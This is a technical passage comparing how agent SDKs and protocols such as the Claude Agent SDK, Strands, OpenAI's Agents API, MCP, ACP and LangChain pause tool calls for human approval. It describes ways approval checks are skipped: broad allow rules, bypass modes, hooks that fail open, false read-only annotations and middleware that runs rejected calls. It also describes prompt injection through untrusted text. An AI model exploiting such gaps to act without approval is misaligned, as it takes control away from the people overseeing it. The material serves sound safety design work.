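Developers can choose the `dontAsk` mode for programs that run unattended. The SDK then refuses any call that would otherwise reach the callback. It also refuses calls that match an ask rule. Claude Code has had a similar setting, `denyInsteadOfPrompting`, since 6 November 2026. It refuses any call that would otherwise wait for the user and lets the agent continue.

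#### Calls that never reach the callback

Because `canUseTool` comes last, the SDK doesn't call it if an earlier step has already approved the tool use. In the configuration above, `checkCancellation` might ask a manager about orders worth more than €200. If a colleague later adds `mcp__shop__cancel_order` to `allowedTools`, perhaps after seeing cancellations fail in a test, the SDK approves every cancellation at the fifth step. The callback still works for other tools, but the SDK no longer calls it for cancellations, even for orders above €200.

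An allow rule can also cover a whole server. For example, `mcp__shop__*` approves every tool on the `shop` server, including any added later, so that server's tools run by default again. The developer has to name a particular server before the asterisk, because Anthropic's SDK ignores broader entries such as `*` or `mcp__*`.

In `bypassPermissions` mode, the callback runs for only a few calls, such as those that match an ask rule. Subagents inherit the mode from the main agent, and Anthropic warns that they may have different instructions and behave with less restraint.

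The TypeScript SDK prints a `CLAUDE_SDK_CAN_USE_TOOL_SHADOWED` warning when a developer supplies a callback that these settings will mostly or partly disable. It checks for `bypassPermissions` and for `allowedTools` entries that consist only of a tool's name. In the shop's case, the warning would include `mcp__shop__cancel_order`. The warning appears once, when the program sets up the query, and doesn't block anything.

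The warning doesn't cover the `acceptEdits` mode or entries that approve only certain commands, such as `Bash(ls *)`. This is reasonable because a developer who writes one of those has usually thought about what it permits. A more serious gap is that the check can't detect allow rules from settings files. By default, the SDK also reads the project's `.claude/settings.json`, so a rule there may approve a tool without appearing in the program's code.

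A developer who wants to examine every call can move the check into a `PreToolUse` hook. Hooks run first, and a hook's denial holds even in `bypassPermissions` mode. But if a hook crashes, the action goes ahead unless the developer has set `onFailure: "block"`, an option Anthropic added on 3 November 2026. For example, if the shop's hook crashed because the database it used to look up order values was down, a cancellation covered by an allow rule would go through unchecked. OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to have the system refuse an action when its review times out or becomes unavailable, and the same precaution makes sense for payments and cancellations.

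In the TypeScript SDK, a developer can also protect a single custom tool by giving it the policy `always_ask`. No allow rule can then approve the tool, but `bypassPermissions` still can.

#### The starting mode since version 2.1.302

All of this assumes that the program starts in `default` mode. According to Anthropic, it does from version 2.1.302 of Claude Code, the program on which the SDK runs, unless the developer or a settings file sets another mode. Anthropic's guide doesn't give the starting mode for earlier versions.

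The change may be related to Claude Code itself. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic (2026) made automated review the starting mode for new command-line sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. If programs built on the SDK had picked up that mode, a model would have approved calls that developers expected the SDK to refuse, so Anthropic would have had good reason to separate the two defaults. This is a guess, since the announcement covers only the command line. A developer who sets the mode explicitly gets the same behaviour whatever the earlier default was.

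### Strands: approval for every tool without an exemption

Strands Agents, an open-source SDK from Amazon Web Services, combines the two approaches. Tools run without approval until the developer attaches a handler called `HumanInTheLoop`. Once attached, it asks about every tool except those on its `allowed_tools` list, as Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* explains. The shop would write:

```python
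agent = Agent(
    tools=[look_up_order, cancel_order],
    interventions=[HumanInTheLoop(allowed_tools=["look_up_order"])],
)
```

Strands requires approval for unlisted tools, the reverse of LangChain's rule, so a new `refund_order` or a renamed `cancel_order` still needs approval. If somebody renames `look_up_order`, Strands will also require approval for look-ups, and support staff will soon complain. Those complaints are a much better way to discover that the list is out of date than a wrongly cancelled order.

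A developer can turn this off by putting an asterisk in the list, which exempts every tool. The list `["*", "!cancel_order"]` exempts every tool except `cancel_order`, so new tools run without approval and renaming `cancel_order` removes its approval requirement. Strands therefore also supports LangChain's rule, but the developer has to configure it explicitly.

The handler also has a trust option, off by default, that lets a person answer "t" to approve a call and all later calls to the same tool in that session, whatever their arguments. A manager who answers "t" to the cancellation of order 123 has also approved the cancellation of order 456, if the agent requests it later in the session. The handler always prompts for tools that the developer has marked with an exclamation mark.

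Strands' companion package of ready-made tools had a separate safeguard. In the 2025 versions, tools such as `shell`, which runs commands, prompted for consent in the terminal before acting, unless the environment variable `BYPASS_TOOL_CONSENT` was set to `true`. The check was part of the tool, so it worked without the handler, but an equivalent tool that a developer wrote had no prompt by default.

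### OpenAI's Agents API runs MCP tools

OpenAI released the Agents API, its hosted agent service, in public beta on 10 September 2026. The Responses API requests approval by default before calling an MCP server, but OpenAI's *MCP connections* describes no approval step for the Agents API. The service finds the server's tools, calls them and returns the results to the agent, and OpenAI adds that "your application does not need to handle each call."

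The rest of the documentation is consistent with this. The API's reference page, also titled *Agents*, doesn't include `require_approval` among the fields of an MCP connection. OpenAI lists only two reasons a session can stop and wait for the developer's application: the agent has called one of the developer's functions, or the session needs its computing environment connected. *Session webhooks* gives the same two. The sample code in *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) connects an agent to a company's monitoring server without any approval setting, and the documentation doesn't seem to offer one it could have used.

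A shop that moved its agent from the Responses API to the Agents API and connected the same delivery server would therefore lose its approval step. The agent could redirect parcels as soon as the model called `redirect_parcel`. The shop could prevent this by removing the tool with `allowed_tools`, but then the agent couldn't use it even with approval.

The shop can keep both the tool and the approval by offering `redirect_parcel` as a function, which its own code runs, and having that code ask a person before it contacts the delivery company. One of OpenAI's sample applications, an agent that responds to outages, requests approval for recovery actions. Approval is therefore possible on the service, but the developer has to build it.

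Shell commands don't pass through the developer's application either. According to OpenAI's *Architecture*, the service runs them directly in the agent's environment, which may be an OpenAI sandbox or a machine the developer provides, such as a laptop. When the developer provides the machine, their program manages the connection but doesn't forward individual commands, so it has no natural place to stop one.

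OpenAI has added some controls since the launch. When it introduced browser use on 29 September, it left approval of website access to the developer's application. On 30 October it added optional automated review for eligible projects. Neither addition lets the developer have a person approve an MCP call. The service is still in beta, so this could change quickly.

### Authorship, location and harm

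The defaults in this group might depend on who wrote the tool, where it runs or how much harm it can do. The table compares the main cases.

| Product | Tool | Written by | Runs on | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses API | Tool on a remote MCP server | Server's operator | Operator's machines | Ask |
| Responses API | Connector, such as Gmail search | OpenAI | Outside service | Ask |
| Claude Managed Agents | Built-in tool, such as `bash` | Anthropic | Session's environment | Run |
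| Claude Managed Agents | Tool on an MCP server | Server's operator | Operator's machines | Ask |
| Claude Managed Agents | Custom tool | Developer | Developer's program | None; developer's code decides |
| Claude Agent SDK | Shell command that changes files | Anthropic | Developer's machine | Refuse |
| Claude Agent SDK | File read in the working directory | Anthropic | Developer's machine | Run |
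| Agents API | Shell command | OpenAI | Sandbox or developer's machine | Run |
| Agents API | Tool on an MCP server | Server's operator | Operator's machines or session's environment | Run |
| Strands, with the handler | Any tool not exempted | Anyone | Developer's program | Ask |

Claude Managed Agents runs Anthropic's own tools without approval and asks before running other people's, so who wrote the tool explains that product's defaults fairly well. But the Claude Agent SDK refuses commands from Anthropic's own shell tool unless the developer approves them, and the Responses API asks before using OpenAI's own connectors. In the Agents API, OpenAI calls tools without approval even though it didn't write them and hasn't checked them.

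Anthropic's hosted service and its SDK both let the model run shell commands, but their approval defaults differ because the commands run in different places. A bad command in the hosted service damages an environment set up for the session, whereas in the SDK it may damage the developer's own files. That would justify stricter treatment in the SDK. OpenAI's Agents API runs commands without approval wherever the environment is, even on the developer's laptop.

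Potential harm plays the smallest part in determining which calls need approval by default. The Claude Agent SDK does consider harm, since reading a file in the working directory needs no approval and changing one does. The Responses API asks for approval to search public documentation just as it does for a bank transfer. Claude Managed Agents lets `bash` delete a folder without approval but asks before an MCP tool checks the weather. Vendors have little choice with outside tools, because they can't tell from a tool's name and description how much damage a call will do.

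An explanation based on who controls the tool fits more of the cases than any of the other three. OpenAI's Responses API and Claude Managed Agents ask for approval when data or actions pass to a service whose operator can change the tool after the developer has looked at it. Neither asks about functions in the developer's own program, where the developer can read the code and decide what to check. This would also explain why most libraries run the developer's own functions without asking by default. It fits the connectors too, because the data still goes to an outside service even though OpenAI supplies the link.

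OpenAI applies its own argument for caution about outside servers in only one of three products. The Agents API calls outside tools without approval, and tools on MCP servers that a developer connects through the OpenAI Agents SDK also appear to run by default. The origin of the software doesn't explain which products ask for approval. The Claude Agent SDK grew out of a coding agent that asks its user for permission, and it kept a strict default. The Agents API did not, although it runs on the software behind Codex, which also asks before it goes beyond the user's project.

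## What the Model Context Protocol asks for and what it leaves open

A product can call Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools without approval, as OpenAI's Agents API does, and still comply with the protocol. The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls but doesn't require it, and the messages between client and server have no field for the person's decision.

### What the server receives

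An MCP client first sends `tools/list`, and the server replies with each tool's name, description and argument schema. To run a tool, the client sends `tools/call`. If the shop offered `cancel_order` on its own MCP server, a request to cancel order 123 would look like this in the newest version of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
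  "params": {
    "name": "cancel_order",
    "arguments": {"order_id": 123},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "shop-support", "version": "1.0"},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The fields under `_meta` give the protocol version, the client application and the optional features it supports (none, in this case). The MCP specification's *Tools* page defines no field for the client to report that someone approved the call.

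Before the client sent this request, a manager may have read the order number and clicked "allow", a second model may have reviewed the call, or the library may have run it by default without any review. The request is the same in each case, so the shop's server can't distinguish them. If the cancellation turns out to be a mistake, the server's log won't show whether a person agreed to it.

The specification requires servers to control access, and an access token can establish that the support agent may cancel orders in general, but not that anyone agreed to cancel this one. A shop that ran both the client and the server could add a private field to `_meta` naming the manager who approved the call. The server would still have to trust the client to fill it in correctly, and other companies' clients wouldn't send it.

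A company can also intervene between the two. In the July 2026 version, requests over HTTP carry the tool's name in a header, so gateways can route and authorise calls without reading their contents, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. The header contains nothing about approval either, but the shop could use it to block `cancel_order` for agents that it doesn't trust to ask for approval.

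### SHOULD, MUST and must

According to the specification, a "human in the loop" SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call. The overview on the Model Context Protocol's official site takes its definitions of MUST and SHOULD from BCP 14, a document that many internet standards use, and they apply only when the words are capitalized. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. A client that runs every call without asking can therefore conform to the specification. If an agent works through a queue overnight, the lack of anyone available to approve calls would probably be a good enough reason.

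The sentence just before this recommendation leaves its form open: "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model". The Model Context Protocol's page on tools is also not quite consistent about when to prompt for confirmation. Near the top, it recommends confirmation prompts for "operations", without limiting which ones. The security list at the end recommends them for "sensitive operations" but doesn't define the term. If the shop's client showed a prompt before cancellations but not before look-ups, it would follow the second recommendation and arguably fall short of the first.

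That security list also recommends that clients show a tool's inputs to the user before calling the server, to prevent data leaks. OpenAI gives much the same reason for requesting approval in the Responses API. The list is stricter for servers, which MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean their outputs, while every item for clients is a SHOULD.

One sentence in the overview sounds much stricter: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". A host is the application that contains the client, and "any tool" would include `look_up_order`. But this "must" is in lower case, so by the overview's convention it isn't a formal requirement. The maintainers add that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level and that implementers SHOULD build consent into their applications. Someone who read only the overview could easily conclude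 that MCP makes approval compulsory.

None of this has changed since the first version. The protocol's original tools page, from 5 November 2024, has the same sentence about a human in the loop, and the overview (Model Context Protocol, 2024) has the same lower-case "must". The July 2026 release broke compatibility in several places, but *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists nothing about approving tool calls.

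The maintainers did tighten a related rule on elicitation, a feature introduced in June 2025 that lets a server ask the user a question. Under the June version of the Model Context Protocol (2025), applications SHOULD provide clear ways to decline or cancel. The November version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) made the client's duties a MUST. The table compares the first version with the three latest. Its last column covers sampling, in which a server requests text from the client's model.

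| Version | Person able to deny tool calls | User able to decline a server's question | Person able to deny sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | SHOULD | Not in the protocol | SHOULD |
| 2025-06-18 | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| 2025-11-25 | SHOULD | MUST | SHOULD |
| 2026-07-28 | SHOULD | MUST | Feature deprecated |

The reason for the difference is probably practical. Asking the user a question only makes sense when a user is there, so requiring a "decline" button adds little burden, whereas requiring a prompt before each tool call would put every unattended agent in breach of the specification.

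### Questions from the server

Elicitation lets the shop's server request confirmation from the user. When the client calls `cancel_order`, the server can hold off and return an `input_required` result with a question such as "Cancel order 123?". The client shows the question to the user, then sends the original call again with the answer attached. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three answers: `accept`, `decline`, and `cancel`, which means the user closed the dialog without choosing. The server cancels the order only if the answer is `accept`.

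Before July 2026, a server that used elicitation to ask the user a question had to keep a connection open until the user answered. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, had put off using elicitation for this reason. Its head of product said in the release announcement that the change would let Supabase's tools ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

Because the client sends the call twice, the server has to check that both calls concern the same order. Otherwise a faulty or malicious client could get approval to cancel order 123 and then send that approval with a call to cancel order 456. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) provides a field for this check, `requestState`, which the client must return unchanged. It recommends that the server store a digest of the call's main arguments and a short expiry time in this field,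 and protect both against tampering.

The server may ask the user for confirmation only if the client has declared support for elicitation. The client in the example above declared nothing, so the shop's server would have to either cancel the order without confirmation or refuse to cancel it. The developer of an MCP server therefore has to choose a default too.

An `accept` also doesn't prove that the user approved. The specification defines it as the user's explicit approval, but also describes the client as collecting answers "from the user or other sources", and a program that accepted every request would send the same response. The shop can get better evidence from elicitation's URL mode, in which the server supplies a web address and the user responds on the server's own page. The shop could require the user to log in there and record the confirmation without relying on the client. The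 specification intends this mode for passwords, payments and other sensitive operations. It would be tedious for ordinary cancellations, but perhaps worthwhile for expensive ones.

### Tool annotations

Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach annotations to a tool, which describe how it behaves. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explained in March 2026 what a client should assume when one is missing:

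| Annotation | What it indicates | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | `false` |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | `true` |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | `false` |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties, such as websites | `true` |

A tool without annotations is therefore treated as one that may be destructive. If the shop didn't annotate `look_up_order`, a client that followed these assumptions and requested approval before destructive calls would do so before every look-up. This is the closest MCP comes to a default approval prompt. However, the specification doesn't require clients to base their prompts on annotations, and the maintainers acknowledge that clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious assumptions.

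A server's operator writes its annotations and can write false ones. If the delivery company labelled `redirect_parcel` as read-only, a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would let the agent redirect parcels without approval. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and writing that clients MUST consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, in the reference for the official TypeScript library, is close to Hosmer's position and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

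Clients still have to decide which servers to trust, and according to the maintainers, most treat installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it. A user who adds the delivery company's server has then vouched for its labels, probably without knowing that it has any.

A client could still safely act on any annotation that makes it stricter, whoever wrote it, because a false `destructiveHint: true` only causes an unnecessary prompt. The danger is in annotations that make it less strict, since a false `readOnlyHint: true` can remove a necessary prompt.

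Annotations already affect who reviews a call in at least one product. Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent explores a project and proposes changes before making them. When automated review is available in that mode, a model, rather than the developer's approval callback, reviews calls to any MCP tool that its server marks as read-only, unless an allow rule has already approved the call.

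Even an accurate read-only label doesn't make a tool safe to run without approval. `track_parcel` changes nothing, but its arguments can carry a customer's phone number to the delivery company. The maintainers also cite what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": an agent that can read private data, encounters text from untrusted sources and can communicate externally. An attacker who controls some of that text can trick the model into sending the data out. A tool that searches email gives the agent access to private data, but annotations on that tool can't show how dangerous it is, because that depends on what other tools the agent has.

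The maintainers wrote that many servers ship without annotations, but gave no count. In *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, olaservo (2026) reported that only one of the 18 tools in Everything, the project's own example server, had annotations, and added them to the rest. The project merged that change in May 2026, more than a year after annotations entered the specification. One example server can't represent thousands of real ones, but developers learn from it and copy it.

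Software can also fill in missing hints with the wrong values. ToolUniverse, a library of scientific tools from a Harvard laboratory, sets `readOnlyHint` to true and `destructiveHint` to false by default, the reverse of MCP's assumptions. These defaults suit the database queries its developers had in mind. But if somebody added a tool that wrote to a database and left the defaults alone, clients would receive explicit hints that the tool was read-only and non-destructive, although nobody had considered whether it was.

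#### Proposals for more annotations

By March 2026, contributors had filed five formal proposals for new annotations or related features, though the charter of the Model Context Protocol interest group that reviews them gives the number as six. The proposals include `secretHint`, `unsafeOutputHint` and a set of trust and sensitivity labels that GitHub and OpenAI drafted together after finding gaps in production. All would give clients more information for deciding when to ask a person for approval, but none would report the answer to the server.

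Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, commented on an early draft of one proposal that it was unclear how it would change a client's behaviour. The maintainers have since made this the first question they ask about any new annotation. They also ask whether the proposal is a hint or a contract. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, they want the guarantee to come from the authorisation layer, the transport or the program that runs the tool. By that test, an approval that a server could rely on is a contract and does not belong in an annotation.

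The July 2026 release included none of these proposals. According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents consider confirmations a nuisance and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations than MCP currently has. A compulsory approval step seems unlikely soon because the agent developers oppose it.

### Approval of sampling requests

Sampling lets a server send a request to the client's model, the reverse of the usual direction. The delivery company's server could use it to have the shop's model summarise a customer's complaint, without needing its own account with a model provider. Since the server writes the prompt, the shop has reason to check it.

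The Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended two human checks for sampling, in which a server requests a response from the client's model, and one for tool calls. A person SHOULD be able to deny the sampling request, view and edit the prompt before the model receives it, and review the response before the server receives it. The overview of the same version added, with "must" in lower case, that users must explicitly approve any sampling request.

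Few clients supported sampling. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) lists human approval first among the things that made it complex to build, followed by model selection, security and support for tools. The proposal cites a table of client features as evidence of low adoption, but it gives no evidence of how much approval contributed compared with the other causes. Servers could also call a model provider directly, which may have mattered more.

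The maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026. It still works, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) says it can be removed no earlier than the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. Van Gent expects security to improve, because a malicious server will have one fewer way to inject prompts and extract data through the client. But if the delivery company has its own model summarise the complaint, nobody at the shop will be able to see or edit the prompt.

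### The Agent Client Protocol's permission request

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which connects coding agents to editors, has the approval message that MCP lacks. This is probably because in ACP the agent runs the tools but the editor displays the user interface, so the agent needs a way to request approval through the editor. An MCP client is already part of the application the user sees, so it can show a prompt without sending a message to the server.

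Before running a tool, an agent using the Agent Client Protocol (ACP) can send `session/request_permission` with the details of the call and a list of options. Each option has one of four kinds: `allow_once`, `allow_always`, `reject_once` and `reject_always`. The editor returns the option the user selected. In version 2, the agent can describe a shell command and the directory where it would run, and the editor reports a dismissed prompt as cancelled. The designers want editors to show a generic prompt or decline if they don't recognize a future kind of request.

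However, the agent and the editor can each skip asking the user. Under the Agent Client Protocol, the agent MAY request permission, and the editor MAY answer automatically according to the user's settings. Software between them can also answer, such as the system described in Rivet's *Approvals*, which allows every request by default. An `allow_once` response permits the agent to proceed but doesn't indicate whether anyone read the request.

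A GitHub discussion titled *Proposal* suggests requiring agents to send a permission request before they write a file or open a terminal, or at least before they touch credentials and system files. The author considers the existing mechanism well designed and objects only that agents may ignore it. The change would make agents ask, but it wouldn't guarantee that a person decided unless the protocol also stopped allowing editors to answer automatically.

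An agent using ACP also doesn't pass its user's approval on to the MCP server. If a coding agent asked its user for permission and then called `cancel_order` on the shop's MCP server, the server would receive the same `tools/call` as before.

### Settings from the tool's author

Anthropic has added its own marker to MCP. A server operator can set `anthropic/requiresUserInteraction` in a tool's metadata. Claude Code, from version 2.1.199, then sends each call to the developer's approval callback, even if an allow rule covers the tool. In `dontAsk` mode, it refuses the call instead. If the shop marked `cancel_order` this way, a colleague could not accidentally remove the approval step by later adding the tool to `allowedTools`.

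This avoids the trust problem that limits `readOnlyHint`, because the marker can only make a client stricter. A dishonest server could use it only to annoy people with unnecessary checks. But the marker still depends on the callback, which is code and may approve everything. Clients from other vendors will also ignore a key they don't recognise, so they would treat `cancel_order` like any other tool.

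OpenAI used an earlier version of this idea in custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that it launched in 2023. A GPT could call an outside service through "actions", and the service's description could include a flag, `x-openai-isConsequential`. If the flag was true, ChatGPT asked the user before every call. If it was false, the user could choose to always allow the action. If the developer left the flag out, ChatGPT treated GET requests, which by convention only read data, as not consequential and all other web requests as consequential.

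This rule would have separated the shop's look-ups from its cancellations without anyone configuring approval, if the shop's service followed the convention. An MCP client can't apply the same rule, because over HTTP it sends every tool call as a POST request, whether the tool reads an order or cancels one.

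## How a run pauses for approval and resumes

If the shop's developer sets `needs_approval=True` on `cancel_order`, the library pauses the run before each cancellation. The developer's code then has to store the paused run, show the call to a person, collect their answer and return it to the right run. Writing this code is most of the work of adding approval, and mistakes in it can leave an order open after a person approved its cancellation, or cancel an order after they rejected it.

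### One cancellation in the OpenAI Agents SDK

Suppose a customer writes "Please cancel order 123" and the model requests `cancel_order` with that number. The SDK evaluates the tool's approval rule and looks for an earlier decision on the same call. If it finds none, it returns without running the tool. The result has an `interruptions` list with one pending item, which gives the tool's name, its arguments and the agent that made the request. The shop's code takes over from there:

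```python
result = await Runner.run(agent, "Please cancel order 123.")

while result.interruptions:
    state = result.to_state()
    save(state.to_string())        # the run can now wait
    for item in result.interruptions:
        if await ask_manager(item.name, item.arguments):
            state.approve(item)
        else:
            state.reject(item)
    result = await Runner.run(agent, state)
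```

`to_state()` returns a `RunState`, which holds what the SDK needs to continue the run. The shop can store it as text in a database or a queue, and a different process can load it later. The shop has to write `save` and `ask_manager` itself. After the manager answers, the code passes the state back to the runner, and the same run continues from where it stopped.

OpenAI tells developers to resume from this state instead of starting a new user turn. If the shop sent the model a message such as "The manager agrees", the model would probably request the cancellation again. That request would need its own approval, because an approval normally covers a single call.

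The code uses `while` because a resumed run can pause again, for instance if the model tries to cancel a second order. If the code didn't check `interruptions`, no manager would see the request and order 123 would stay open.

Approval is supposed to catch the model picking the wrong order, but the pending item, `{"order_id": 123}`, doesn't show whose order it is, what it is worth or what the customer wrote. For a manager to check the model's choice, the developer has to look up the order and show its details next to the customer's message.

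A run can pause and resume without a person's approval, because the code after the pause determines whether a person decides. OpenAI's short `cancel_order` sample approves every pending item in code. The longer sample in OpenAI's approval guide pauses in the same way, but then prints the tool and its arguments in the terminal, asks for approval, and treats any answer other than "y" or "yes" as a rejection.

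For some tools, the SDK can approve or reject a call in code without pausing the run. The shell and patch tools accept an `on_approval` function for this, and hosted MCP tools accept `on_approval_request`. A shop could use one of these functions to reject any command that touches its payment files.

The developer can also set `always_approve=True` so that an approval covers every later call to the same tool in that run, much like the trust option in Strands. The SDK saves the decision with the state, so it still applies if the program restarts.

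### Threads, checkpoints and four answers in LangChain

LangChain saves the paused run itself. Its agents run on LangGraph, a library that executes an agent as a graph of steps called nodes. When the approval middleware pauses a call, LangGraph writes the state to storage through a checkpointer, which the developer supplies when creating the agent. It files the state under a thread ID that the developer has chosen for the conversation. To resume, the shop sends the decision with the same thread ID:

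```python
config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "customer-789"}}
result = agent.invoke({"messages": [customer_message]},
                      config=config, version="v2")

# A manager looks at result.interrupts and agrees. Then:
agent.invoke(Command(resume={"decisions": [{"type": "approve"}]}),
             config=config, version="v2")
```

The OpenAI SDK gives developers the state to store, whereas LangChain stores it for them but leaves them to keep track of the thread ID. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains that a new ID starts a new thread with an empty state. LangChain's samples use the `InMemorySaver` checkpointer, which keeps everything in the program's memory, so a restart would lose any cancellation waiting for an answer. LangChain recommends using a database in production. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026), a guide to building business processes on the library, warns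 that a paused case cannot complete without a checkpointer.

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested such mistakes on Deep Agents, a ready-made agent from LangChain, in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*. When they rebuilt the agent with the same storage and thread ID, the pending call survived and the answer took effect, but with empty storage the pending work was lost. When they sent an approval on the wrong thread, the requests on both threads stayed pending. In the shop, either mistake would leave an order open, which is easier to fix than a wrong cancellation.

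A LangChain reviewer can give four answers, where OpenAI's guide describes only approval and rejection.

| Answer | What happens to the call | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| `approve` | It runs as the model wrote it | The tool's result |
| `edit` | It runs with the reviewer's arguments | The result, after a note that a reviewer changed the call |
| `reject` | It does not run | An error message, with the reviewer's reason if there is one |
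| `respond` | It does not run | The reviewer's message, as a successful result |

With `edit`, a manager who notices that the customer meant order 132 can correct the number and let the cancellation proceed. LangChain advises reviewers to keep edits small, because a large change may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool again. For the same reason, the note to the model includes an instruction not to repeat its original call.

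`respond` is meant for tools whose whole purpose is to ask a person something. It is risky for `cancel_order`. If a manager typed "No, this order has already shipped" as a response, the tool wouldn't run, but the model would receive the text as the result of a successful cancellation and might tell the customer that the order was cancelled. The plain setting `"cancel_order": True` permits all four answers. The shop can remove the risky one:

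```python
interrupt_on={
    "cancel_order": {"allowed_decisions": ["approve", "edit", "reject"]},
}
```

#### Code that runs twice

When LangGraph resumes a paused node, it reruns the node from the beginning, not from the line where it stopped. This matters most when a developer pauses inside a tool by calling LangGraph's `interrupt()` function. If `cancel_order` emailed the customer "We are looking into your cancellation" and then called `interrupt()`, the customer would get the email before the pause and again after the manager's answer. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat.

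In a LangChain forum post, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer complained that this rule forces teams to split one step into two nodes, the first for the work and the second for the pause. The developer had found an internal flag that shows whether a node is resuming, but LangGraph also sets it when retrying a failed node, so it would be unreliable in a product.

Xia and colleagues tested what happens when a developer ignores the rule. They gave an agent a programming task and put a finished edit and a pending one in the same node. On resuming, the agent made the finished edit again, whether the reviewer had approved or rejected the pending one. After an approval, the duplicate edit stopped the program from compiling. When each tool call ran in its own task, LangGraph saved every result and repeated nothing.

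Error handling in the same function can also prevent the pause. `interrupt()` pauses the run by raising an exception, an error signal that LangGraph catches further up. Programmers often wrap risky code in a block that catches every exception, so that one failure doesn't crash the program. If `interrupt()` is inside such a block, its exception never reaches LangGraph and the run doesn't pause. If `cancel_order` caught the exception, logged it and carried on, it would cancel the order without approval.

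### Several calls waiting at once

If a customer asks the shop to cancel two orders, the model may request both cancellations in one reply. The OpenAI SDK treats each request as a separate pending item, so a manager can decide on order 123 now and leave order 456 for later. When the run resumes, the SDK carries out the decision on order 123 and pauses again for order 456.

By default, LangChain puts both requests into one pause, and the shop has to send back a list of answers in the same sequence. A dashboard that sorts requests by value could easily get this wrong. If sorting reversed the two requests, and the manager approved cancelling the cheap order but rejected cancelling the expensive one, the program would have to put the answers back in the original sequence before replying. Otherwise LangChain would cancel the expensive order and keep the cheap one.

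Since version 1.4.6, developers can set `interrupt_mode="per_call"`, which creates a separate pause for each call and matches answers by identifier. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release. However, if a program sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others may run while LangChain still lists those calls as pending. If a manager then answers those calls again, the tools run twice, which is probably harmless for an order cancellation but not for a refund. Sending one answer at a time avoids the problem.

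The per-call mode also blocks rejected calls more reliably. In the batched mode, LangChain records a rejection as a message in the conversation, and a router, the code that chooses the next step, then withholds the rejected call. Other middleware can bypass the router by sending the agent straight to its tools. Xia and colleagues wrote middleware that did this and ran 18 programmed tests, which combined the two modes, three routes and three responses (approval, rejection and no answer). Both modes worked on the normal route. On the two routes that skipped the router, the batched mode failed four of six tests. Three calls ran before anyone was asked, and one ran after the reviewer rejected it. The per-call mode passed all nine of its tests because it checks the answer when the tool runs.

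Most agents have no middleware that jumps to the tools, so most teams would never see this failure. But jumping to the tools is a documented feature, and a LangChain user had reported the same problem in September 2026. A developer who added such middleware for an unrelated purpose would have no reason to suspect that it affected approvals.

### Long waits

A paused run can wait for almost any length of time. LangGraph waits indefinitely, and LangChain's *interrupt* announcement describes runs that resume months later or on another machine. Cloudflare, which hosts agents, offers an approval step that can also last for months without keeping the agent running. Temporal makes a platform for long-running programs, and its sample *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* uses no computing power while it waits.

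The order may change while the run is paused. If the parcel for order 123 leaves the warehouse on Sunday and a manager approves the cancellation on Monday, the library will still run the call with the arguments it saved. The easiest protection is to have `cancel_order` check the order's status again just before cancelling and return an error if the order has shipped.

A developer at the shop could also rename an argument or swap the model while a call is waiting, and the saved run might then not work with the program that loads it. OpenAI suggests storing a version marker with the state so that the program can resume an old run with matching code. It also warns that the saved state includes the application's own context data. That data shouldn't contain passwords if the shop keeps the state in a database for a week.

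Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guarded Commits* that the problem is keeping approvals separate from the process that acts on them. A log entry with a manager's name and the word "approved" doesn't show what the manager saw or which version of the shop's rules applied. It also can't block the action, because the program that carries out the action doesn't check the log.

In this design, a small program called an adapter holds the password for the irreversible action, and the agent has no access to it. The system stores each approval as a record with the evidence the reviewer saw. Before acting, the adapter checks that the run went through the required approval step, that the decision was made under the policy version fixed at the start, and that the content it is about to use exactly matches what the reviewer approved. If a system reuses an old approval, it must create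 a new record showing that the circumstances match. If any check fails, the adapter blocks the action, and the system may ask a person again.

With this design, the shop's agent couldn't cancel an order without a matching approval, however badly the rest of the program behaved. The shop would still need to check whether the order had shipped, unless the adapter also compared the order's status. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the idea by reconstructing approval records from 271,035 traces of public code reviews, translations and writing assistance. This shows that the records are feasible, but they didn't compare the design with an approval system in use. The design also works only if the agent can't reach the password, and they note that coding agents can usually reach the user's credentials.

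### Runs with no person present

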